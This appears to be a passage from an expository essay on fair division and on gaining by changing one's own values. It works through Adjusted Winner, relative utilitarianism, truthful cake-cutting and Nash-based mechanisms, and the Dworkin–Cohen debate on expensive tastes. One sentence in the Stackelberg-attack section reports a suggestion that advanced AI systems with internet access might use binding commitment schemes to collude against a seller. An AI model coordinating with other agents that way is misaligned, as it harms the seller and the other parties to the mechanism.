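Ann keeps 99% of the orchard, which is worth 0.990 × 70 = 69.3 points by her original values, 11 more than before. Ben gets the lake and 1% of the orchard, and his total drops from 58.3 to 50.5.

In general, if Ann puts *a* points on the orchard and Ben puts *b*, with *a* the larger and neither below 50, she keeps the fraction 100/(*a* + *b*) of it. Lowering *a* therefore raises her share until she reaches Ben's number. The procedure uses the bids both to decide who wins a good and to measure how well off the winner then is. If Ann bids 70, it treats her as having done very well and has her compensate Ben. If she bids 51, she still wins the orchard, but the procedure treats her as barely ahead.

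So Ann gains by resembling her rival, even though both official totals drop from 58.3 to 50.5 when she moves to 51. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame argue in a later version of the paper by Salame and colleagues that both parties' totals rise as their bids move further apart, and they prove that each party gets exactly 50 only when the bids are identical. The test confirms that the 50.5 totals are accurate, so anyone who checked the result would find two honest people with equally satisfying shares.

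The most Ann can win this way is 70 points, by getting the whole orchard. Ben has kept his values, so he gets at least 50 points by them, and the best share for Ann that leaves him with 50 is the orchard.

### Overshooting

If Ann goes two points further, to 49 for the orchard and 51 for the lake, Ben outbids her on the orchard. She wins the lake but gives up 1% of it, which leaves her with 0.990 × 30 = 29.7 points by her original values, about half of what she would have had without changing them.

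She therefore has to know Ben's values well. Suppose she moves to 51, but Ben values the orchard at 52 and the lake at 48. He gets 97% of the orchard, and she gets the lake and the other 3%, worth 32 points by her original values. Had she kept those values, she would have had 57.4. She gains 11 points if Ben is at 50 but loses about 25 if he is at 52, so the change is worthwhile only if she is at least 70% sure that he is at 50 and not 52.

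A more careful Ann could stop at 55 and 45. She would then get 66.7 points if Ben puts 50 on the orchard, which is three quarters of the possible gain, and she would still win the orchard if he put 54 on it. Salame and colleagues conclude that honesty may not be the best policy but is the only safe one. This matters more if Ann really changes her values than if she lies, because a liar can put down new numbers next time, while Ann may find her new values hard to change back.

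### When Ben changes too

Ben can do the same from the other side. Suppose Ann stays at 70 and 30, and he comes to value the orchard at 69 and the lake at 31. Ann wins the orchard with 70 points, and he wins the lake with 31. She has to hand over much more than before:

70*p* = 31 + 69(1 − *p*), so 139*p* = 100 and *p* = 0.719.

Ben gets the lake and 28% of the orchard. By his original values, this is worth 50 + 0.28 × 50 = 64.0 points, compared with 58.3 if he had kept those values. Ann gets the other 72% of the orchard, which is worth 0.72 × 70 = 50.4 points to her.

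If both change, each has moved towards where the other used to be, and they pass each other. Ben now bids 69 for the orchard against Ann's 51, and she bids 49 for the lake against his 31. He wins the orchard, she wins the lake, and he keeps a fraction *q* of the orchard:

69*q* = 49 + 51(1 − *q*), so 120*q* = 100 and *q* = 5/6.

By their original values, Ben's five-sixths of the orchard is worth 5/6 × 50 = 41.7 points to him, and the lake and a sixth of the orchard are worth 30 + 11.7 = 41.7 to Ann. The official totals are 57.5 each, so the division looks nearly as good as the honest one.

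| By original values | Ben keeps 50 and 50 | Ben shifts to 69 and 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps 70 and 30 | Ann 58.3, Ben 58.3 | Ann 50.4, Ben 64.0 |
| Ann shifts to 51 and 49 | Ann 69.3, Ben 50.5 | Ann 41.7, Ben 41.7 |

Each heir wants to shift only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. The two firms faced a prisoner's dilemma, because paying the bonus was better for each whatever the rival did.

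A perfect lie detector helps whoever changes first, because in chicken there is an advantage in being seen to commit first, much as a visible contract helped the house buyer. If Ann changes early and Ben sees her certified result of 51 and 49, he can gain at most about half a point by changing in response, so he may as well stay as he is. An unverified claim would give him less reason to hold back, because Ann could still alter it.

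Aziz and colleagues looked for equilibria of the procedure when each party may put down any points. An exact equilibrium may not exist, because Ann can always do slightly better by moving from 51 to 50.1 and then to 50.01. But there are always pairs of bids that neither party can improve on by more than a tiny amount. In one such pair, Ann is honest and Ben nearly copies her, and in another the roles are reversed. The resulting divisions are very close to the two market divisions that Sobel found when the parties bargain over the estate, in which Ann gets either the whole orchard or five sevenths of it.

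Exact equilibria do exist if a tie always goes the way that suits one fixed party best. Aziz and colleagues prove that these equilibria are envy-free and efficient by the parties' true values, and that the two true totals add up to at least three quarters of what honesty would give. The sum can also be higher than under honesty. When only Ann shifts, it is 119.8 instead of 116.7, because less of the orchard passes to someone who values it less. The bad outcome in the table, where both get 41.7, happens when each heir prepares for a rival who stays put, and it isn't an equilibrium.

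### What the liar can still undo

If both heirs had only lied, they could repair the damage by swapping shares. When both shift, Ann gets exactly the share Ben would have had if both had been honest, and he gets hers, so the swap returns each of them to 58.3 points.

Two heirs who have really changed their values won't swap shares, even though by their original values both would be better off if they did. Ann, who now splits her points 51 and 49, values her own share at 57.5 and Ben's five sixths of the orchard at 42.5. Ben, who now splits his 69 and 31, also thinks he has the better share.

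Ann also runs this risk when she is the only one to change. Suppose a neighbour offers her a lake 5% larger than Ben's in exchange for her 99% of the orchard. By her new values, the lake is worth 51.5 and the orchard 50.5, so she accepts, whereas she would have refused if she had only lied about her values. By her original values, the trade takes her from 69.3 to 31.5, well below the 58.3 she would have had if she had not changed them.

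Actually changing her values therefore helps Ann get what she originally wanted only if the new Ann never has a chance to trade it away, or if she changes back in time. The test catches lying, which is the safer way to cheat, but not a real change of values, which is riskier and so may deter some people.

### A procedure with less to gain

Salame and colleagues describe another procedure by Brams and Taylor, Proportional Allocation, which divides each good in proportion to the points the two parties put on it. Ann would get 70/120 of the orchard and 30/80 of the lake, worth 40.8 + 11.3 = 52.1 points to her. Ben's share would also be worth 52.1 points to him.

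If Ann came to value the goods at 51 and 49, she would get about half of each, worth 50.2 by her original values, so becoming more like Ben now hurts her. Her best option is to exaggerate slightly in the other direction, to about 71 and 29, which gains her less than a hundredth of a point. With the two paintings, the best reply to an honest rival is to be completely honest. As long as the other party doesn't change, each party gains almost nothing by lying, and so almost nothing by changing their values.

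But each heir gets 52.1 points instead of 58.3, because the procedure gives Ben part of an orchard that Ann wants more and Ann part of a lake that Ben wants more. Both would prefer the honest result of Adjusted Winner. Fully truthful rules, such as those for cutting a cake, raise the same problem of how much the parties must give up.

### Why everyone gets the same hundred points

Both procedures give each party the same number of points. Without this limit, a party could gain by changing how much it cares about everything at once.

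One simple rule gives each good to whoever values it most, which maximizes the total value the heirs receive. If Ann multiplies all her values by ten, she values the orchard at 700 and the lake at 300. Ben values each at 50, so Ann gets both.

Under Adjusted Winner without the limit, the same change would leave her with 13% of the orchard and nothing else, because the procedure equalizes the heirs' totals and even a small share of the orchard would give her many points. She would do better to divide her values by ten. At 7 and 3, she gets the whole orchard and 81% of the lake, worth 94.3 by her original values. This is Smith's trick with the fruit. Wanting more helps under a rule that maximizes total satisfaction, while wanting less helps under one that equalizes it.

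Normalization stops both by rescaling each heir's values to a total of 100, so 700 and 300 become 70 and 30 again, and so do 7 and 3. It works only if each party gets a single budget, because a party that sends several representatives with 100 points each multiplies its total. It also means that an heir who really does care ten times as much about everything gets no more than one who doesn't.

### Adding up normalized wants

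Economists call the sum-maximizing rule with normalized values relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) defines it as rescaling each person's utility so that the worst outcome counts 0 and the best counts 1, then picking the outcome with the largest sum. The paper shows that this is the only rule satisfying a set of weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) instead derives the rule from a requirement of impartiality between people whose preferences conflict.

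Each heir's worst outcome is getting none of the estate and their best is getting all of it, so the rule amounts to giving each good to whoever puts more of their 100 points on it. It does not then transfer goods to equalize the heirs' point totals.

This changes which values are advantageous. Suppose Ben values the orchard at 80 and the lake at 20, while Ann still values them at 70 and 30. The rule gives Ben the orchard and Ann the lake, because 80 + 30 is more than 70 + 20. If Ann comes to want only the orchard, at 100 and 0, the rule gives it to her, because 100 + 20 is more than 80 + 0. By her original values, she goes from 30 points to 70, while Ben falls from 80 to 20.

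So under this rule, a party gains by caring only about the good that both sides want. Doing so under Adjusted Winner, which rewards a party for resembling its rival, would have lowered Ann's result against this Ben from 53.3 to 38.9.

Ben can defend himself by having values that half the estate satisfies completely, because the rule looks at how much more satisfied each party would become. Suppose he counts the orchard as 80 units and the lake as 20, and gets 2 points for each unit up to 50 units and nothing after that. If the narrow Ann got the whole orchard, he would have only the lake, worth 40 points to him, and the sum would be 140. If she gets five eighths of the orchard, he has exactly 50 units and 100 points, and the sum is 162.5. The rule chooses this division because no other gives a larger sum. By Ann's original values, her share is worth only 43.8 points. She would do better to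 keep those values, which would get her the lake and three eighths of the orchard, worth 56.3.

That last division is what the heirs would buy in a market where each had a budget of 50 and the goods cost 80 and 20. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, proves a general version for any number of parties. If everyone chooses which utility function to declare, the equilibrium outcomes include every division that a market with equal budgets could produce from their true values, subject to the same limit on demand as in his bargaining theorem. He also gives conditions under which there are no other equilibrium outcomes unless people randomize.

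Strategic behaviour can thus make this rule fairer. If both heirs were honest, Ann would get 30 of her 100 points. In the market division she gets 56.3, and anyone who can buy half of everything gets at least 50. Ben gets 50 instead of 80, and their combined total falls from 110 to 106.3.

### Other ways to put people on one scale

Rescaling by the range between best and worst is one way to normalize. The economist Amartya Sen mentioned another, which sets the worst outcome at 0 and makes the values of all the outcomes add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer a third, which gives everyone's values the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose Ann and Ben have to choose one of ten plans for the estate. One of them loves a single plan, the other hates a single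 plan, and each is indifferent among the remaining nine. Under range, the gap in value between the single plan and the other nine is 1 for both people. Under Sen's total, it is 1 for the first person and only 0.11 for the second, although their preferences are mirror images. With everyone's variance set to 1, it is 3.3 for both. For someone who likes five of the plans equally and dislikes the other five equally, the gap between the two groups is 1 under range, 0.2 under the total and 2 under variance.

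Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to scaling by range because it favours people, or moral theories, that sort everything into two categories. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Once both theories are rescaled to the same range, a lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. This implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if she were only 0.000001% confident in the second theory.

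Normalizing by variance gives such a theory less weight than one with a few extreme outcomes, which is one reason they favour it. But someone who can choose what to want can exploit it in a different way, by wanting something narrower. The gap of 3.3 for someone who wants only one plan out of ten would grow to about 10 if there were a hundred plans. Normalizing by range would keep the gap at 1.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that if a normalization, or choice of scale, leads to efficient outcomes and doesn't let one party dictate, it is vulnerable to lying, and so also to a genuine change of values.

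## A cake divided by a truthful rule

Adjusted Winner and relative utilitarianism reward a party for changing what it wants, but a strategyproof rule doesn't, as long as the party's rivals stay the same.

The proof starts from the definition of such a rule. With Ben's values *v* fixed, the share Ann gets with her original values *u* is worth at least as much to her as the share she would get by reporting any other values *u′*:

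*u(f(u, v))* ≥ *u(f(u′, v))*.

If Ann really changes her values to *u′*, or sends a delegate who holds *u′*, the rule receives the same values as if she had falsely reported *u′*. She therefore gets *f(u′, v)*, which by her original values is worth no more than the share she would have received otherwise.

The inequality assumes that Ann uses her share in the way that best serves her original values. If her values really change, she may not, just as Smith might let his extra fruit rot. A real change can therefore turn out worse than a lie by her original values, but never better.

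If a rule isn't strategyproof, someone can gain in some situation by lying about their values, and so also by really changing them to match the lie. Chen and colleagues illustrate the lie with the procedure in which one party cuts and the other chooses. Suppose Ann and Ben also inherit 1,000 metres of coast. Ann wants as many metres as possible, and Ben wants only the first 10, where there is a jetty. If Ann cuts the coast into two parts she likes equally, she gets 500 metres. If she came to value the jetty as much as the other 990 metres together, she would cut at 10 metres, Ben would take the jetty, and she would get the other 990.

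### A coast that one heir wants only in part

Chen and colleagues designed their truthful rule for parties who each want only certain parts of the cake and value every metre of those parts equally. One of their examples is a shared computer that each researcher can use only at certain hours.

For every possible group of parties, including groups of one, the rule divides the length of cake that at least one member wants by the number of members. The group with the lowest average goes first, and each member gets that average length, all of it from parts the member wants. The rule then repeats this with the remaining parties and cake, and throws away whatever nobody wants.

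Suppose Ann wants all 1,000 metres of the coast and Ben wants only the first 300. The average length per person is 1,000 metres for Ann alone, 300 for Ben alone and 500 for the two together. Ben alone has the lowest average, so he goes first and gets his 300 metres, and Ann gets the other 700.

Ben already has everything he wants, so changing his values can't help him. If he came to want the whole coast, each would get 500 metres, and his 500 might not include the part he used to want. Ann can get more than 700 metres only if Ben gets less than 300. That happens only if the average for Ann alone, or for the two together, is below 300, and then Ann also gets less than 300. For example, if she came to want only the first 500 metres, the average for the two together would be 250, so each would get 250 metres and the rule would throw the other 500 away.

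The contest is closer if Ben wants the first 600 metres. The lowest average is now 500 metres, for the two together, so Ann gets the 400 metres that only she wants and 100 of the metres that both want. She could try to look needier by losing interest in 100 of her own 400 metres. The average then falls to 450, and she gets 300 metres of her own and 150 of the shared ones. She has given up 100 metres to gain 50, and Chen and colleagues prove that she can never get a better rate. If she instead comes to want metres she didn't care about before, she gets those metres but no more of the shared ones.

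The rule would no longer be truthful if it gave unwanted coast to somebody instead of throwing it away. Suppose Ben wants only the first 300 metres, and Ann gets any coast that neither of them wants. If she came to want only the first 300 metres too, she would get 150 of them plus the unwanted 700, for a total of 850 metres, all of which she originally wanted. Bu and colleagues mention a later rule that is truthful without throwing anything away.

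Ann's values might also change in a way she can't express under the rule, for instance if she comes to like the beach twice as much as the rest. She would still have to hand in a list of the parts she wants, and she could have handed in the same list before she changed. The proof therefore covers this change too, provided her original values fit the rule. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (Aziz and Ye, 2013) extends the rule in two ways to parties who like some parts more than others, but neither version is strategyproof for such parties.

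### Equal pieces and a random draw

Mossel and Tamuz (2010), in *Truthful Fair Division*, described a rule that works for any values, and Chen and colleagues found the same rule independently. With *n* parties, it cuts the cake into *n* pieces, each worth exactly 1/*n* of the whole by every party's reported values, and hands them out at random. Such a division always exists, although the general proof doesn't show how to find it.

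Whatever Ann reports, she has the same chance of getting each piece, so on average she gets 1/*n* of what the whole cake is worth to her. Changing her values doesn't change this average share either. If she reports honestly, she gets exactly 1/*n* every time.

Ann gives the estate's two properties 70 and 30 points, and Ben gives them 50 each. The only way to divide the estate into two pieces that both heirs find equal is to halve each property, so each heir gets 50 points. If Ann came to share Ben's values, the whole orchard and the whole lake would also count as equal pieces, and the rule could assign them by coin toss. By her original values, Ann would then get either 70 or 30 points, which is still 50 on average.

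Economists call such a rule truthful in expectation. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) points out that this amounts to being truthful for risk-neutral parties. Suppose Ann enjoys risk, so that *x* points are worth *x*² to her. Her sure 50 points are worth 2,500, and the toss between 70 and 30 is worth 2,900 on average. She therefore gains by coming to share Ben's values, even though the rule is truthful in expectation. A cautious Ann would lose by doing so, because the toss adds risk without raising her average of 50 points. Bu and colleagues add that a trustworthy source of randomness is expensive and that the losers of a draw may feel cheated.

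Mossel and Tamuz also have a rule that gives each party more than 1/*n* on average when the parties' values differ. It first draws a division at random. If every party's share is worth more than 1/*n* by that party's own report, the division stands. Otherwise, the parties get the equal pieces. Ann's report doesn't affect which division is drawn, so by changing her values she can only block a division that was good for her or let through one that was bad.

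The improvement can be small for the estate. If the rule draws Ann's fraction of each property at random, with all fractions equally likely, only one draw in 14 gives both heirs more than 50 points. On average, Ann gets 50.5 and Ben 50.3. A rule that always proposed giving Ann 90% of the orchard and Ben the rest of the estate would also be truthful, and would give Ann 63 points and Ben 55. But whoever chose that division would have had to guess that Ann was the one who loved the orchard.

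Mossel and Tamuz prove that no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee each of two heirs exactly half when their values are the same and more than half whenever they differ. If Ann and Ben both value the whole estate evenly, such a rule gives Ann a share worth half to Ben. Now suppose Ann originally cares only about what is in that share. If she comes to value everything evenly, she gets all of it. To be truthful, the rule must also give her all of it when she keeps her original values, but then Ben gets only half, which is less than he was guaranteed.

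### The price on the estate

The simplest truthful rule for dividing the estate gives each heir half of each property, whatever anyone reports. Each heir gets 50 points, compared with 58.3 under Adjusted Winner if both are honest.

According to Menon and Larson, the economist Schummer proved in 1996 that when the goods are fixed in advance, the only truthful and efficient rule lets one party dictate the outcome. Any other truthful rule will sometimes produce a division that both parties could improve on, such as one in which Ann owns half a lake that Ben wants more than she does.

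Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed a truthful rule that does respond to what people want, the partial allocation mechanism. It first finds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' values. It then lets each party keep only a fraction of its share and throws the rest away. The fraction depends on how much the party's presence costs the others. With two parties, it is

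(what the other party gets in the Nash division) / (what the other party would get alone).

The product of Ann's and Ben's points is largest, at 70 × 50, when Ann gets the orchard and Ben gets the lake. Without Ann, Ben would get the whole estate, worth 100 points to him instead of 50, so Ann keeps 50/100 of the orchard. Without Ben, Ann would get 100 points instead of 70, so Ben keeps 70/100 of the lake. Each ends up with 35 points, and half the orchard and 30% of the lake go to waste.

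Ann's final result is her value for her Nash share multiplied by the fraction she keeps. This equals the product of the two heirs' values, divided by what Ben would get alone. Ann can't affect what Ben would get alone, and the rule already chooses the division with the largest product. If she reports her original values, the rule therefore maximizes her own result, so she can't gain by changing them.

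Here both heirs would have done better by taking half each. The partial allocation mechanism is more useful when there are many parties with different tastes. If each of ten heirs wanted a different one of ten houses, equal division would leave each with a tenth of the house they wanted. The mechanism would give each heir the whole house, because no heir's presence reduces what the others can get.

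Cole and colleagues prove that every party keeps at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of what the Nash division would give it, and at least half when there are two equal parties. They also show that no truthful rule can guarantee two parties more than three quarters of their Nash values, or a large number of parties much more than half. For two goods, *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) describes a truthful rule that gives all *n* parties the same fraction of their Nash values, at least *n*/(*n* + 1). Ann and Ben would each get at least two thirds of their Nash values, or 46.7 and 33.3 points.

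Another option is to accept some manipulation and limit how much anyone can gain. If the heirs used the Nash division without throwing anything away, Ann would get 70 points and Ben 50. Ben could raise his share to about 64 by moving his values close to Ann's. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, report that under this rule no party acting alone can more than double its result by misreporting. By the argument above, the same limit holds for a real change of values.

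### Why a cake is harder than an estate

Chen and colleagues asked whether any non-random rule for dividing a cake could be both truthful and fair when parties may like some parts more than others. Bu and colleagues proved that none can, even if fairness means only proportionality, there are only two parties, both put some value on every part of the cake, and the rule may throw pieces away.

Their proof compares six situations. Suppose a truthful and proportional rule existed and were applied to the coast. The argument produces four quarters, P, Q, R and S, each 250 metres long and possibly made up of scattered strips.

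| | Ann likes | Ben likes | The rule must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything equally | everything equally | P and Q to Ann, R and S to Ben |
| 2 | everything equally | almost only R and S | P and Q to Ann, R and S to Ben |
| 3 | R and S twice as much as P and Q | almost only R and S | P and R to Ann, Q and S to Ben |
| 4 | almost only P, with R a distant second | almost only R and S | P and R to Ann, Q and S to Ben |
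| 5 | everything equally | P, R and S about equally, hardly Q | P and Q to Ann, R and S to Ben |
| 6 | almost only P, with R a distant second | P, R and S about equally, hardly Q | no division works |

In the first row, a fair rule has to give each heir half the length, and the labels just record who got which half. In each later row, the division depends on the heirs' fair shares and on what they could gain by imitating another row. In the second, Ben could get all of R and S by coming to like everything equally, so the rule must give him at least that much. Ann still needs 500 metres for a fair share, so Ben gets R and S and nothing more. In the third, Ann can't get more than 500 metres, because otherwise the Ann of the second row, who only counts metres, would adopt these values. Within that limit, the only division that is fair to both gives each of them half of P and Q together and half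 of R and S together.

The sixth row combines the Ann of the fourth with the Ben of the fifth. Ann could get P and Q by coming to like everything equally, as in the fifth row, so the rule has to give her nearly all of P. Ben must not get much more than half of R and S, because otherwise the Ben of the fourth row would adopt his values. Ben likes three quarters of the coast about equally, so his fair share is one and a half quarters. He gets about one quarter from R and S and needs half of P for the rest, but Ann already has nearly all of P.

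The theorem also shows that no truthful rule can guarantee each party even 97.4% of a proportional share, or about 48.7% of the cake. Bu and colleagues left open whether a truthful rule could guarantee a smaller share.

The theorem doesn't apply to halving the orchard and the lake, because the shore fixes the boundary between them. On the coast, only the parties know where their tastes change, and Chen and colleagues show what goes wrong if a rule relies on their reports. Suppose the rule cuts the coast at every boundary that anyone reports, and gives Ann the left half of each stretch and Ben the right half. Ben wants the whole coast, and Ann wants only the first 500 metres. If she says so, the rule cuts at 500 metres, and she gets the first 250 metres and another 250 that she has no use for. If she came to want the whole coast evenly, the rule would not cut at 500 metres, and she would get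 the first 500 metres, which is everything she originally wanted.

The partial allocation mechanism doesn't guard against such boundary changes. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) extends the mechanism's 1/*e* guarantee to cakes, but needs a separate analysis of how much parties could gain by lying when dividing a cake.

A rule could ignore the reports and give Ann and Ben alternate strips one metre wide. This rule is truthful, and it is nearly fair if tastes change only every hundred metres or so, but it would be very unfair to an heir who cared only about the other's strips.

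The theorem also doesn't apply if everyone's values rise in the same direction. On a web page, for example, every advertiser prefers a higher slot to a lower one, though some care more than others. Bu and colleagues give a truthful and envy-free rule for this case. With two parties, the rule cuts the page wherever Ann's values change and gives her the lower half of each stretch. Her value is constant within each stretch, so she gets exactly half by her own values. Ben gets the upper halves, which are worth at least half to him. Ann can't gain by misreporting where her values change, because the lower half of any stretch is never worth more to her than the upper half. The restriction matters because someone who prefers the bottom of the page can't report that preference under this rule.

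Bu and colleagues also offer a fair rule for all step-shaped values that is truthful in a weaker sense. Anyone who lies to gain more risks getting less than a proportional share. This deters a party who doesn't know what the others want but, as with Adjusted Winner, does little to stop one who does.

### Rivals who respond

Under a strategyproof rule, Ben has no reason of his own to change his values when Ann changes hers. But the heirs can still make their changes depend on each other, and then the rule offers less protection.

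Suppose Ann might come to want only the orchard, and Ben only the lake. The table gives the results under the partial allocation mechanism, in points measured by their original values.

| | Ben keeps 50 and 50 | Ben comes to want only the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps 70 and 30 | Ann 35, Ben 35 | Ann 70, Ben 35 |
| Ann comes to want only the orchard | Ann 35, Ben 50 | Ann 70, Ben 50 |

Neither heir's change affects their own result, as truthfulness requires. But each change helps the other heir, because a party whose presence doesn't leave the others worse off keeps its whole share. If they agree to change together, Ann doubles her points, Ben gets 15 more, and nothing is wasted. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, unlike the firms that paid their managers for sales.

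Ann could also use a threat. If she changed her values to 51 and 49, she would still get 35 points, but Ben could keep only 51% of the lake, or 25.5 points. Suppose she can bind herself to do this unless Ben comes to want only the lake. If he complies, he gets 35 points and she gets 70. So a conditional change of values can double her points, even though she gains nothing from any unconditional change under this rule. The threat wouldn't work if both properties were simply halved, because neither person's values would affect the shares.

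In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) found the same weakness in the second-price auction, a famous truthful rule. Winners pay the highest losing bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose two identical items are for sale, and three buyers value one at $6, $8 and $10. The two highest bidders win, pay $6 each, and gain $2 and $4.

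The $10 buyer now publishes a computer program that binds her to bid two cents if the others commit to bidding one cent, and to bid as usual if they don't. If they agree, she gets an item for almost nothing, and the other two have an even chance at the second item. That chance is worth $3 to the $6 buyer, who would otherwise get nothing, and $4 to the $8 buyer, who would otherwise gain $2. So both agree, and the seller gets next to nothing. The scheme works only if the buyers' values are fairly close together, since a buyer who expects a large gain from the ordinary auction would refuse the even chance. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that such attacks may matter for predicting how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

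Rivals can also respond to previous reports if the parties report one after another. Bu and colleagues credit *Cake Cutting*, by Bei, Chen and colleagues, with an earlier proof that no rule for dividing a cake in this setting is both truthful and proportional.

### Groups, and people who care about other people's shares

If several parties change their values together, they get what they would have got by lying together. A rule is group-strategyproof if no group can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another, so under such a rule no group can do this by changing its values either. Aziz and Ye prove that Chen and colleagues' rule is group-strategyproof for parties who value all the parts they want evenly. So even if Ann and Ben plan their changes together, one of them can gain on the coast only at the other's expense.

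Without this property, groups can do much better than individuals. Huang and colleagues find that under the Nash division, a group can't more than double every member's result at once. But if the members only require that nobody loses, one member of a group of *c* can get up to *c* + 1 times as much as before, or ten times as much in a group of nine. A party that can pose as several people could form such a group by itself.

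The proof that the partial allocation mechanism is truthful also assumes that Ann cares only about her own share. A spiteful Ann could lower Ben's result from 35 points to 25.5 by changing her values to 51 and 49, and a generous Ann could raise it to 50 by coming to want only the orchard. Either change would leave her own result at 35 points, so she would gain by making it.

In *Truthful Cake Cutting Mechanisms with Externalities*, Li, Zhang and Zhang studied parties who count, as part of their own benefit, a percentage of the value that others report for the pieces those others receive. According to Bu and colleagues, Li, Zhang and Zhang found that Chen and colleagues' rule also works in this setting. Fairness needs new definitions when parties are affected by each other's pieces, and Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang extended both proportionality and envy-freeness to such cases in *Externalities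 in Cake Cutting*.

### What happens after the division

Even a rule that ignores everyone's values protects only the division itself from manipulation. After Ann and Ben split both properties in half, each owns half of something the other wants more, so they will probably trade.

Suppose they bargain, Nash's rule predicts the result, and each keeps 50 points if the talks fail. With their original values, Ann trades her half of the lake for part of Ben's half of the orchard. She then owns 86% of the orchard and has 60 points, while Ben has 57.1. If she instead comes to value the orchard at 51 and the lake at 49, she gets 99% of the orchard, worth 69.3 points by her original values, and Ben gets 50.5. The same change gave her the same division under Adjusted Winner.

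If Ben has also shifted his values, to 69 and 31, they trade in the wrong direction. Ann takes the whole lake and Ben takes 85% of the orchard. By their original values, she gets 40.3 points and he gets 42.6, so both would have been better off keeping their halves.

The heirs could rule this out by agreeing never to trade, but they would then get only 50 points each. Even so, Ann's new values might help her elsewhere. For example, becoming risk-neutral doesn't help her when the estate is halved, but it raises her share of the $100 in cash from $33.30 to $50.

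## Expensive tastes and the auction with equal budgets

If the heirs halve the estate, neither can get a larger share by changing values first, because the shares don't depend on what anyone wants. Philosophers disagree about whether people's shares of society's resources should depend on what they want. Under one ideal, equality of welfare, people get whatever resources make them as well off as everybody else. Welfare can mean either enjoyment or having one's preferences satisfied.

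Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, tested this ideal with the case of a rich man writing a will for his several children. One is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, and one is a poet with humble needs. Most people think the blind child should get more, but they would not give someone more because they need champagne to be as happy as others are with beer.

Dworkin also imagined a man named Louis, who lives in a society that equalizes welfare. Louis deliberately develops a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. He now needs more money than other people to be equally well off, so his society has to give him a larger income.

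### What Louis gains

Suppose Louis and Mary share 30 units of resources, and each gets one unit of welfare from each unit of resources. They get 15 units each. After Louis acquires his taste, he needs two units of resources for each unit of welfare. To make the two equally well off again, the society gives Louis 20 units and Mary 10.

| Resources Louis needs per unit of welfare | Louis's share | Mary's share | Welfare of each |
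|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Smith got more fruit in the same way, by liking fruit less. Louis has lost a third of his welfare by his new values, and Mary has lost a third of hers. Whether Louis has gained by his original values depends on how he spends his 20 units. Spending them on hens' eggs and beer, as he would have before, would give him a welfare of 20, which is 5 more than he had. But he now buys plovers' eggs and claret. If he would originally have enjoyed these no more than hens' eggs and beer costing half as much, they are worth only 10 by his original values, so he has lost by those values too. He would have done better by them if he had only pretended to have the new tastes and spent the 20 units on hens' eggs and beer.

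If Mary also acquires a taste that doubles what she needs, they are back to 15 units each, with a welfare of 7.5.

The loss is much smaller in a larger society. Suppose 1,000 people share 15,000 units and only Louis changes. His share rises from 15 to almost 30, and everyone's welfare falls from 15 to 14.985. Even by his new values he has lost almost nothing, so a small side benefit, such as the company of other wine lovers, would make the change worthwhile.

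Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, gives a reason to judge some changes by the new values. If someone reflects carefully and correctly concludes that the new values are better, satisfying them should count for more than satisfying the old ones. A Buddhist who becomes a Hindu in this way needn't be worse off, even if the new religion makes harder demands. This wouldn't apply to Louis if he took up claret to get a bigger income, since he never asked whether claret was better.

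### Who should pay for a taste

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people should pay for their own tastes. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes his example of two people, one satisfied with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls measured shares in primary goods, such as income and liberties, which people need whatever else they want. By this measure, the wine lover has no claim to extra income. Rawls argued that citizens help to form their own preferences. In his view, people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair to give them less because others lacked the foresight or self-discipline to do the same.

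Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls declined to reward effort because it depends partly on a person's luck in talents and circumstances. Cohen asks why people who are only partly responsible for their tastes should bear the whole cost of them, when people who are partly responsible for their effort get no reward for it.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon thought the strength of a person's claim depends on how important the interest behind it is when judged from outside. In his view, it made no difference whether an intense interest began with a decision or with a series of chance encounters. A man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but he has a weaker claim to help with the monument than with food.

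Dworkin thought that we can't explain why Louis should be refused without first deciding what his fair share is, and that we can't decide this by looking at welfare. He therefore proposed equality of resources, under which society compensates people for a lack of resources, including mental and physical powers, but not for their tastes or ambitions. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he counted as handicaps.

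Cohen would also refuse Louis, but because Louis chose his taste. He contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Paul has as much money as Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could easily go fishing too, but he can't help hating it. Dworkin would give Paul nothing extra, but Cohen would subsidize his photography, because he thinks an expensive taste that someone can't help is bad luck, like a disability.

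Cohen also doesn't accept that only unwanted cravings deserve help. Someone who loves music that is expensive to hear usually wishes the music were cheaper, not that he could lose the taste. But if he could unlearn the taste, Cohen thinks society should usually offer to pay for that instead of compensating him for having it.

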